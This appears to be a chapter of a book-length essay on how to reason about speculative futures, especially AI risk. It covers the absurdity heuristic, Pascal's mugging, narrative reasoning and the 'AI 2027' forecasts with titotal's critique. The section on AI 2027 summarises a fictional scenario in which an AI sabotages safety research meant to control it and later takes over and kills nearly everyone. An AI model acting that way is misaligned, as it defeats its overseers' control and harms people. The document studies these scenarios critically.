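In 1913 American prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud for telling the public that the human voice could be sent across the Atlantic "before many years". They called such statements absurd and deliberately misleading. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses the case to illustrate the absurdity heuristic, the habit of judging an event improbable because it doesn't resemble familiar events. He accepts that the heuristic usually works, since most objects do fall when someone lets go of them.

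Yudkowsky thinks people's sense of what is absurd misleads them in three situations. They may know the underlying law, and a calculation that a helium balloon will rise should override the impression that things fall. They may have abstract evidence, such as statistics, that contradicts the surface impression. Or the surface pattern may itself change over the period in question, which he thinks is normal for forecasts fifty years ahead. He claims that over the last few centuries, people who cried "absurd" predicted the future worse than they would have by saying "I don't know". He doesn't conclude that anything can happen, and points out that as far as we know, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy.

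One reader objected that Yudkowsky's sample is biased because it starts from things that happened and asks which of them once sounded absurd, which leaves out the absurd predictions that failed. Another reader replied that calling something absurd still expresses very high confidence that it won't happen, and that being wrong even a few times at that level of confidence is a serious error.

The strangeness of a forecast can justify giving it a low probability, but not one close to zero. Suppose ten forecasts sound absurd and one of them comes true. A common way to score forecasters is to add up the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, so a lower total is better. A forecaster who gave each claim 10% scores 3.3, and one who gave each claim 1% scores 4.7. Both do better than an agnostic who gave each claim 50%, who scores 6.9. But a forecaster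 who gave each claim 0.1% also scores 6.9, and one who gave each claim 0.01% scores 9.2.

A fairer historical test uses a list of forecasts written before the results were known. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts judged the list and rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate. Widespread business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best rated, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) concludes that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true.

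Nobody recorded how strange each forecast sounded in 1967, so we can't tell whether the strange ones failed more often. But the list shows that well-informed people willing to look past an idea's strangeness can become badly overconfident in it. Accuracy also varied by field. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, so the other fields together did worse than the overall figure. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts about AI, but less so for brain emulation, which also depends on advances in biology.

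Nobody has time to investigate every odd claim, so everyone needs some way to decide which to ignore. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks it is wrong to refuse to consider evolution because it seems obvious that monkeys can't turn into humans. He also rejects the suggestion that we should each dismiss whatever seems absurd until someone challenges us, because it relies on other people being less lazy than we are.

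### Whether every view of the future is wild

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was sceptical about transformative AI for years, mainly because it seemed too unlikely that he would be living at such an important time. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), he explains why he stopped finding this persuasive. He thinks AI could set off an explosion in productivity this century, after which our descendants, possibly digital ones, could spread through the galaxy. We would then be living at the very start of a period, brief relative to the galaxy's history, in which it goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated.

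Karnofsky compares this with a "conservative" view, in which the same thing happens but takes 500 years, or even 100,000. On a timeline of more than 13 billion years, a delay of 100,000 years is less than one pixel wide, so the conservative also has to believe we live at an extraordinary moment. A sceptic who says expansion will never happen needs a reason. Perhaps space settlement is impossible, or nobody will want it, or humanity will destroy itself and leave no intelligent machines behind. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but would find it very odd to call them overwhelmingly likely. He would not have considered our situation wild if the galaxy were already full of inhabited planets, or if space travel and computers had looked impossible.

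This is a good answer to the objection that we can't be living at a special time, but it gives less support to forecasts with dates. The argument makes a singularity in 2045 and one in the year 100,000 look equally strange only by measuring both against the age of the galaxy. A government deciding what to do about AI needs to know which century to expect a singularity in. Karnofsky accepts that the conservative view lacks the same urgency. The sceptic's position is also less wild than the title suggests, since its author thinks it is more likely than not to be right.

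He adds in a note that "mind uploading is impossible" would also be a wild view, because it implies that human brains are so special that nobody could ever reproduce their functions digitally. This argument supports only the weak form of the brain emulation scenario and gives no reason to expect an emulation within a lifetime.

### Small probabilities and large stakes

The argument from stakes uses expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Thorstad, who doubts that AI self-improvement will be explosive, discusses this kind of reasoning in Reflective Altruism's *The Nontrivial Probability Gambit* (2025). He quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people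 now alive, the expected number of lives saved is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000$$

That comes to $12,500 per life, which is cheap by the standards of safety regulation in rich countries. The spending can be justified even if the catastrophe is unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill compare it with wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, where the risk of dying is about one in a million. But if a malaria programme could save 200,000 lives for the same billion dollars, it would be a better use of the money on this calculation.

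The result changes completely once future people count. A blogger whom Thorstad criticises takes an estimate that the future could contain $10^{52}$ happy people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. He then supposes that some action lowers the risk of extinction by one part in $10^{20}$:

$$10^{52} \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{28} \text{ expected lives}$$

By this calculation, the action is worth more than saving everyone alive today a billion billion times over. Yet nobody could measure a change of one part in $10^{20}$, or have evidence that an action would cause it. The imagined population is so large that any other number in the calculation could be wrong by a factor of a trillion without affecting the decision.

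Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay you with $10^{15}$ days of happy life. If you think there is a one in a trillion ($10^{-12}$) chance that he is telling the truth, the expected repayment is a thousand happy days, so by expected value you should hand over the wallet. If you lower your credence to $10^{-20}$, he can raise the offer to $10^{25}$ days. You can refuse on expected-value grounds only if your credence falls at least as fast as his promises grow, and you have no evidence about how fast it should fall.

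Critics of Pascal's wager have long pointed out another problem with invented probabilities. Someone who can imagine a god who rewards belief can equally imagine one who punishes it. Likewise, you might suspect that the stranger will torture people who give in to muggers, for as many days as he promised happiness. If you give this the same credence as his promise, $10^{-12}$, the two possibilities cancel out. If you give it $2 \times 10^{-12}$, you should keep the wallet. The decision depends on the ratio between two numbers you made up. Thorstad's own example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give it a probability below $10^{-100}$, and thinks the only way out of this "naming game" is to argue about which claims are more plausible.

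One possible remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet recommended ignoring those around 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel those around one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed a threshold of $5 \times 10^{-16}$. The highest of these thresholds is twenty billion times the lowest. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI spending is close to Condorcet's threshold and well above the other two.

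Thorstad raises an objection that doesn't rely on a threshold. He observes that the largest estimates of value assume that the risk of extinction is very high now, will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Without that long period of safety, even if humanity survived this century, it would probably die out soon afterwards. Defenders often say that each of these assumptions deserves at least a 1% chance. But giving an assumption a 1% chance cuts the expected value by a factor of 100, and doing so six times cuts it by a factor of a trillion.

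The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replies that reasonable people disagree about which claims are initially implausible. He thinks Thorstad treats his own starting credences as the default and requires everyone else to supply the arguments. Neither has a neutral way to set those credences, so for populations of $10^{52}$ the dispute is close to a stalemate.

The case for taking hostile AI seriously, though, doesn't depend on such populations. AI researchers' median answer of 5% is far higher than a mugger's one in a trillion, and if it is even roughly right, the lives of people now alive are enough to justify precautions. It is much less clear whether anyone has grounds for saying 5% instead of 0.005%.

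### "If this becomes possible, then we must prepare"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thinks that people who discuss future technologies tend to skip that question. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) is about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but it describes a pattern that occurs in arguments about all three scenarios. A sentence begins by introducing a technology as a mere possibility and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. By then the "if" has been forgotten, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

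Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. If we could ever stop people ageing, we could fairly ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder, but it does not follow that somebody who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Another example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002 such devices let paralysed patients transmit 2 bits a minute, and a few years later the rate was 40. According to the draft, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objects that the draft gives no reason to expect this, and that spelling out words through concentration may not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

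He makes three complaints about such reasoning. First, it relies on credulity, because it confuses what the laws of nature permit with what people can build. Second, it wastes ethical concern, which he considers a scarce resource, on remote futures when present technologies need attention. Deep-brain stimulation already changes patients' moods when it is switched on. Third, talk of transcending human limits is unintelligible, because we can't imagine being something other than what we are and can only picture ourselves as machines with a few settings turned up. This last complaint might trouble someone who hopes to live on as an emulation, but it doesn't affect whether an AI could be dangerous.

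Nordmann accuses Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He added that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann interprets this as meaning that we should take anything seriously unless we can be sure it is impossible. He compares this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists lack absolute proof.

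He prefers how people approached global warming. They first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it. He accepts far-fetched scenarios as thought experiments, since philosophers who use them "do not take them seriously enough to believe them". But when somebody presents a scenario as foresight, he wants us to ask why we should accept this promise now and what it reveals about the people making it.

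The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal in 2008 that a ban on excessively speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, the focus on speculation is a distraction, because ethicists and scientists should concentrate on achieving what is most valuable, and likelihood is only one part of that. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a bad enough outcome is worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely, so considering only "credible" threats would mean neglecting some dangers that deserve a response.

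She noted that Nordmann doesn't attribute the argument about ageing and murder to anyone, and seems to use it only to illustrate how ethical reflection can turn into a demand for action. She also doubted that he wanted scientists to stop speculating, and read him as wanting them to be clear about what their visions would require. She set aside his complaints about exaggerated likelihood and unintelligibility, which she thought were not a compelling case by themselves.

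Roache has the stronger argument about scarce attention. We have to divide it somehow, and dividing it by likelihood alone would mean preparing for minor floods and never for a pandemic. Her method also avoids the mistake that Nordmann describes, since someone who multiplies the stakes by a probability is still treating the outcome as an "if". But the probability has to be estimated, and the exaggeration she set aside is a more serious problem for her than she allowed, because an inflated probability would distort the calculation she recommends.

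Nordmann's criticism of Bostrom now looks mistaken. Bostrom concluded only that the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 was important to consider. Twenty years later, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

Ethicists still disagree along similar lines. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts extreme examples in basic moral philosophy if the theory being tested is meant to cover them. He finds them harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can distract people from urgent problems. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, defend speculative work and warn that it may suffer if all of bioethics has to meet the same standard of practical impact.

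A more practical proposal is to examine the expectations. Nordmann and the science-policy scholar Arie Rip had called for "reality checks" on technological promises before any ethical debate. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agree that promises need checking but think this means asking more than whether a device can be built. They divide a promise into claims that the technology will work, that people will use it, and that it will meet a real need.

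One of their examples is a chip that would let men test their fertility at home. To judge whether it will work, an ethicist should ask who is making the claim, to which audience, and whether they are seeking funds. Visiting the laboratory also helps, since researchers there have to convince their colleagues, not the public. Claims about feasibility, and to a lesser extent about use, tend to be too futuristic. Claims about desirability are not futuristic enough, because they usually assume that people's moral views will stay the same while everything else changes.

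We could treat brain emulation the same way. An advocate has to show that a computer model of a scanned brain would behave like the original, that people would agree to be scanned, and that having a copy who lives on is worth wanting. This is a good way to find the weakest part of a promise and to spot salesmanship, but it doesn't produce a probability. Lucivero and colleagues say that nobody can establish in advance whether such expectations are true, only how plausible a given audience finds them and why. Anyone using Roache's cost-benefit reasoning still has to get a probability from elsewhere.

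### Why vague risks look large

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, but about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He also called the case for AI risk the most speculative in the book. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that the high estimate and the speculative case are connected.

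He imagines hearing about a risk that at first seems to deserve a 10% credence. If we could study it properly, there would be about a 90% chance of discovering that it was not a major threat. His example is overpopulation, which alarmed many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s but proved much less dangerous than they feared. Climate change is comparatively easy to study, because researchers have historical records, tested models and precise concepts such as temperature. The case that misaligned AI is a threat relies on rough analogies and on disputed concepts such as "intelligence" and "objectives". We can therefore reassure ourselves about a risk that is easy to study but remain at about 10% on one that is hard to study, even if neither is a major threat.

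Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. He compares the risks to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being a machine that always pays. One has a model number, so you can call the manufacturer, who will probably tell you that it never pays. The other has no markings. If the first machine never pays, you should be more hopeful about the unmarked one, though you have learned nothing about it. Similarly, someone could reasonably put most effort into AI risk while expecting better-informed people to conclude later that the worry was excessive.

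The argument depends on the 10% figure. One commenter thought that about 99% of the ideas that make people think "maybe that could be a huge threat" would turn out harmless. Even if each of those kept a 1% risk and the remaining 1% were certain to kill everyone, the right starting credence would be only about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible risks, and that he would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. He also suspects that some people who worry about AI start near 50% and wait for evidence to lower the figure, while he starts low and needs persuading.

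The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such figures at all. An insurer can estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to provide a comparable record. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones and calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

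Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the published graph. The written explanations contained ordinary speculation about what a superintelligent machine might do, with no quantitative models of the danger.

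A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much in judging their estimates of very unlikely events either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet if forecasts are graded with the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million of them to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. The same score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number.

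These points undermine the precision of the estimates, but they don't show that the risk is low. One reader asked why, if nobody can estimate the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor were confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They say in a note that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle of democratic government about who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence about AI. Nordmann and Bostrom had the same disagreement about the burden of proof.

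Another reason to distrust the highest estimates is statistical. The largest of many noisy estimates is probably too high, because an estimate that errs upward is more likely to end up the largest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose that ten threats each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000. An analyst's estimates have no overall tendency to be too high or too low, and about two-thirds of them are within a factor of ten of the true value. The largest of the ten will typically be about 3%, some thirty times too high. With a hundred such threats, the largest will typically be about 29%.

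The effect is smaller when the estimates are more accurate, or when one threat really is much worse than the others. The usual correction moves each estimate towards what is normal for threats of its kind, with the vaguest estimates moved furthest. Garfinkel would leave the vague risk at 10%, but his figure is supposed to include this correction already. He is right to stay at 10% if one in ten of the risks that seem this plausible really is a major threat, but if the figure is only a first impression, the curse applies to it in full. Averaging many people's estimates removes their independent errors but not the errors they share, so even a large survey of AI researchers may still have this problem.

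The curse could justify a large reduction in the estimate and still leave a case for precautions. Dividing the researchers' 5% by thirty leaves about 0.17%, or a 1 in 600 chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. The expected toll would still be more than 13 million deaths among people now alive.

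## The view that coherent stories are a sound way to think about the future

Every calculation in the last section started from a probability, and nobody has a reliable way to get one for an intelligence explosion or hostile AI. Some psychologists and forecasters think people can still reason well without one if they work out a coherent story of what would happen and look for places where it fails. Juries, businesses and governments already reason this way.

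### Stories as a way of judging

Walter Fisher, a communication scholar writing in the 1980s, argued that people judge all stories the same way, whether films or job applicants' accounts of their careers. The textbook chapter *Storytelling* states his two tests as questions: does the story "hang together", and does it "ring true"? A story hangs together, or has narrative coherence, if its events fit together, explain one another and leave no gaps. Fisher also wanted the characters to behave reliably, which *The Narrative Paradigm* treats as the ultimate test of coherence. A story rings true if it fits what the hearer already knows and values. Fisher called coherence "narrative probability", which is misleading here because he had no rule for turning it into a credence.

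Fisher accepted that technical fields have their own standards, which stories don't replace. But according to *Narrative rationality and the logic of good reasons*, he thought experts leave those standards behind once they advise people on how to live, as doctors do when they speak publicly about pandemic measures. Their listeners then have to decide whose story is most coherent and reliable. A government is in much the same position when it hears one AI researcher predict disaster and another dismiss the prediction.

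The best evidence that people judge this way comes from research on juries by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. Witnesses give evidence in pieces, out of order and often without explaining people's motives. According to Pennington and Hastie's "story model", jurors arrange the pieces into an account of what happened, fill the gaps by inferring what people wanted, and choose the verdict that matches it.

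Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, explain what makes a juror confident in a story. It should account for most of the evidence, which they call coverage. It should be coherent, with no contradictions, no missing parts and nothing that clashes with how the world usually works. It should also be unique, because a juror who sees another coherent explanation will believe the first one less. In the murder trial of the former football star O. J. Simpson, which ended in his acquittal, the prosecution told a single story timed to the minute. The defence told several, including one in which police officers planted blood and another in which laboratory staff contaminated it.

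Pennington and Hastie tested the model with a murder case they had broken into 119 statements. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) reports that people who voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember statements that fitted that story but that nobody had made. People who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

This shows only that stories and verdicts are correlated. Pennington and Hastie then tested whether stories affect verdicts by playing the evidence to 130 students. They arranged each side's evidence either in the order of the events or witness by witness, as in the original trial. Their 1988 paper, *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, gives the share of students who voted guilty.

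| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same evidence, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. This is strong evidence that people rely on stories, but it is a problem for anyone who recommends doing so, because the order in which lawyers present evidence has no bearing on what the defendant did. The table also suggests that hearing an equally well-told rival story is a remedy. The conviction rate was similar when both sides had story order and when neither did, so a well-told story had most influence when it had no such rival. In later experiments, people followed the story model when they gave one verdict at the end, but not when they revised their judgement after each block of evidence.

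A trial also differs from a forecast because a juror's story has to account for evidence about something that has already happened. A story about 2035 can account for evidence only up to the present, and after that there is little reason to believe it except its coherence.

### Deciding when nobody knows the odds

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, make the bolder claim that for many decisions people have no probabilities to calculate with and use stories instead. Tuckett and Nikolic (2017) put forward an earlier form of this claim in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*.

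Johnson and colleagues contrast thinking in stories with expected-value reasoning, in which a burglar might weigh a 20% chance of being caught against an 80% chance of getting away. This works only if he has some basis for the 20%. Under what economists call radical uncertainty he has none, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes or knows what process produces them. The process may be changing, as when a virus mutates, or it may depend on a single politician's decision or on an invention that nobody has made yet. They cite the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who argue that nobody could have discussed the probability of inventing the wheel beforehand, because having the idea was the invention. An intelligence explosion would presumably depend on many inventions of this kind.

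The theory's main example is a widow who wakes to a strange noise. She looks for a story that explains it, perhaps a burglar or a cat, using rules of thumb such as how similar noises turned out before, until one story feels right. She then uses that story to simulate the future. A burglar may take her possessions if she stays in bed or attack her if she goes downstairs, but he might run away if she brings a baseball bat. She evaluates these futures by how she feels about each one and acts on the one she finds most bearable. Her confidence in the story, the "conviction" of the theory's name, helps her stick to her choice when doubts return. People also share parts of their stories, which helps groups coordinate and learn from what others have tried.

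Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this process is sharply limited, because people usually adopt one story and imagine one future for each choice, without averaging over several. If the widow settles on the cat, she stops thinking about the burglar, even if a burglar was quite possible. This is a serious weakness when thinking about catastrophes. People may ignore a 5% chance of disaster if their favourite story about AI ends well, or ignore every other outcome if it ends in disaster.

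The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the theory with 27 commentaries. In one, announced in the University of Jena's *New publication*, Rouwen Cañal-Bruland and Markus Raab argued that embodied choices bypass narratives. For example, an athlete reacting to a ball has no time to construct a story. Other commentators wanted a richer formal model, doubted that such narratives drive individual decisions, or raised the problem of stories that are useful but fantastically false.

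Split-second choices limit the theory's scope but hardly affect forecasts about future decades. A bigger problem is that a false story can coordinate people and sustain their efforts for generations, so a story's usefulness is no evidence that it is accurate. Johnson and colleagues reply that people can't be good or bad at judging probabilities when a question has no right answer, and they judge decisions by whether they are reasonable instead. This is a fair defence of the widow, but whether machines will kill most people by 2050 has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet.

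It is also difficult to avoid probabilities entirely, as Katja Grace argued about governments. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the same point about law school, which is a worse investment if AI will soon be able to do lawyers' work. Someone who enrols without estimating the chance of that has, in effect, assumed it is small.

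### What writing a scenario is supposed to do

Most people who write scenarios professionally use stories alongside probabilities. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, Britain's Government Office for Science picked six uncertainties about AI, combined them in different ways and turned the results into five contrasting stories. It used coherence only to rule out combinations that could not occur together. The stories leave out any intervention by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and consider how it would fare in each. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends a similar approach to existential risk from AI, on the grounds that neither experts nor forecasting methods can predict AI reliably.

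The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes stronger claims for the method. Its essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes things better. One popular plan is for America to reach artificial general intelligence before China. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would then do with a lead of perhaps a year. America could sabotage China's programme, bargain with China, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. The plan rests on an unstated assumption that getting there first would settle the matter, and anyone writing the story would have to explain how.

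Writing can also expose contradictions. While planning a later scenario, the group wanted America and China to agree to pause AI development. It then realised that a robust agreement would require ways of checking compliance, many of which did not exist, so it added a crash programme to develop them. The group also asks at each step whether every government and company is already doing what best serves its interests. This resembles Fisher's test of reliable characters and has a similar weakness. One reader objected that real leaders often act on ego or whim, so the most coherent story may give them more consistent motives than they have.

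Kokotajlo says in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that writing scenarios has given him ideas he would not otherwise have had. While working at OpenAI, he wrote a private scenario in which one company pulled ahead, and realised that its rivals would then have a selfish reason to call for safety regulation. In a later war game, players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, which let the American and Chinese governments question each other's officials daily about treaty violations. The president also used the detectors to test his own staff's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

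The group acknowledges that stories have drawbacks. A story reads equally smoothly whether its author is sure of a detail or guessing, and writing that something happens "with 38% probability" would be awkward. An author who has filled in many details may feel more confident while remaining confused about the parts the story skips. Events that are easy to imagine may also come to seem more likely, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments. The group therefore treats a plausible story as necessary but not sufficient for a good policy, much as a builder must submit a blueprint to bid for a contract but doesn't win just by having one.

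### How its authors built "AI 2027"

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025). A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2027 its systems are close to automating all coding, and China steals one of them. Over the rest of the year an intelligence explosion produces machines much better than the best humans at every mental task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company carries on, and by 2030 the machines run almost everything and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design, which works.

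The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players took the parts of governments, companies and AIs, and they collected comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. According to the story's introduction, the aim was "predictive accuracy". The team compares the work to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which can prepare officers for a war without predicting its course.

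Only part of the AI 2027 story came from quantitative forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the team estimated computing power early on and used those estimates directly in the story. For the machines' goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the one it considered most likely, which he remembers rating at perhaps 10% or 20%. The models of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards came later. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much work, so they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The year 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, the team considered it the most likely year, or close to it, but the team's median estimates were later because a long delay was possible.

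Lifland also describes a difficulty with choosing the likeliest event at every step. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the likeliest option will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event in five years is

$$1 - 0.97^{60} \approx 84\%$$

A story made only of probable steps would therefore have unrealistically few surprises. He thinks the team may have included too few, but each additional one would have given critics another unlikely detail to attack.

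The slowdown ending began as an attempt to show how things could go well. The team tried to write a version in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe, but could not find one that seemed politically realistic. In the published version, a pause of a few months happens to be enough. Lifland considers the failure to find a realistic version with more time informative, and it shows what the team believes about competition between America and China. It is weaker evidence about the world, because a safe route could exist even if five people failed to imagine one.

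Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang make a different complaint, according to the interviewer at jasmi.news. They say the scenario hides how much influence people still have and makes doom look inevitable. Kokotajlo answers that the story is one of many possible futures and that the probability of exactly these events is extremely small. He hoped other people would write competing scenarios. A contest for alternatives drew about 15 entries, but most were poor, so readers were somewhat like jurors at a trial where only one side presented its evidence in story order.

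### The argument over its numbers

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code behind the scenario's timing. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) concentrates on the forecast of a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as a leading company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two models extends a trend in time horizons measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

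The model gave roughly 40% probability to a curve that starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, much as computing speed did in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. The sum doesn't include the starting value of 15 minutes, so the time horizon of an AI that could manage only one-nanosecond tasks would become infinite on the same date.

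In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replied that an infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds, because the scale measures tasks by how long people need to do them. An AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on human tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. On the nanosecond case, the group says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since progress would be at an earlier and slower stage. These replies make the curve coherent, but they don't show that the speed-up has begun or that 10% is the right rate. The group also concedes that it had spent little time considering other curves.

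titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up the work by only 3% to 30%. This turned out to be a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code had AI multiplying the pace of research by 3.06, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. After the group had dealt with all the errors and suggested improvements from titotal and another critic, the simpler model's median, using Lifland's estimates, moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

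The more complex model's documentation described fitting a curve to scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The group says the fitted curve informed those choices, and it has rewritten the explanation. It also admitted that a widely shared graph of the forecast came from neither model. It paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

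The most instructive part of the critique shows that very different forecasts fit the data. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of only a few months. titotal then drew more curves, each with a plausible account of why progress should follow it. These six curves put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. In Hastie and Pennington's terms, the accounts have decent coverage but no uniqueness. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited its own blog.

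The remaining disagreement is about standards. titotal doesn't object to science-fiction stories or rough models, but thinks people should not treat them as rigorous research or base life decisions on them. The group replies that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's criticism but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. The group is right that a rough model can help, but only if its users know which numbers are guesses, and many readers of "AI 2027" probably didn't. The team had chosen 2027 before it finished the model, so the errors matter less to the story than they first appear to, but the model also never provided much independent support for that date.

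### Insight without evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned against learning about the world from stories at all. He named a fallacy that LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* defines as drawing real-world conclusions from statements invented and selected for fiction. Kokotajlo agrees that most fiction is dangerous to learn from, since its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. He says the main difference between fiction and his scenarios is that his scenarios are an attempt to do so.

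Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010) that a story can offer insight even when it offers little evidence. The distinction makes sense because Bayes' rule doesn't explain how to think of a hypothesis. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from an invented story because it would already have every possibility in mind, but real people consider only a few possibilities and overlook many consequences of what they already believe. The lie-detector game gave its players no evidence that such a machine will work, but it showed them that a treaty that looked unenforceable might become enforceable if it did.

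An insight of this sort can reasonably change how likely someone thinks something is. If someone dismissed a treaty because nobody could check compliance, discovering a possible way to check removes a reason for dismissing it. It would be a mistake to then count the story again as evidence, as though the players had seen the machine work. It doesn't matter much whether the idea came from a novel, a war game or a technical paper, since the next step in each case is to look for evidence outside the story.

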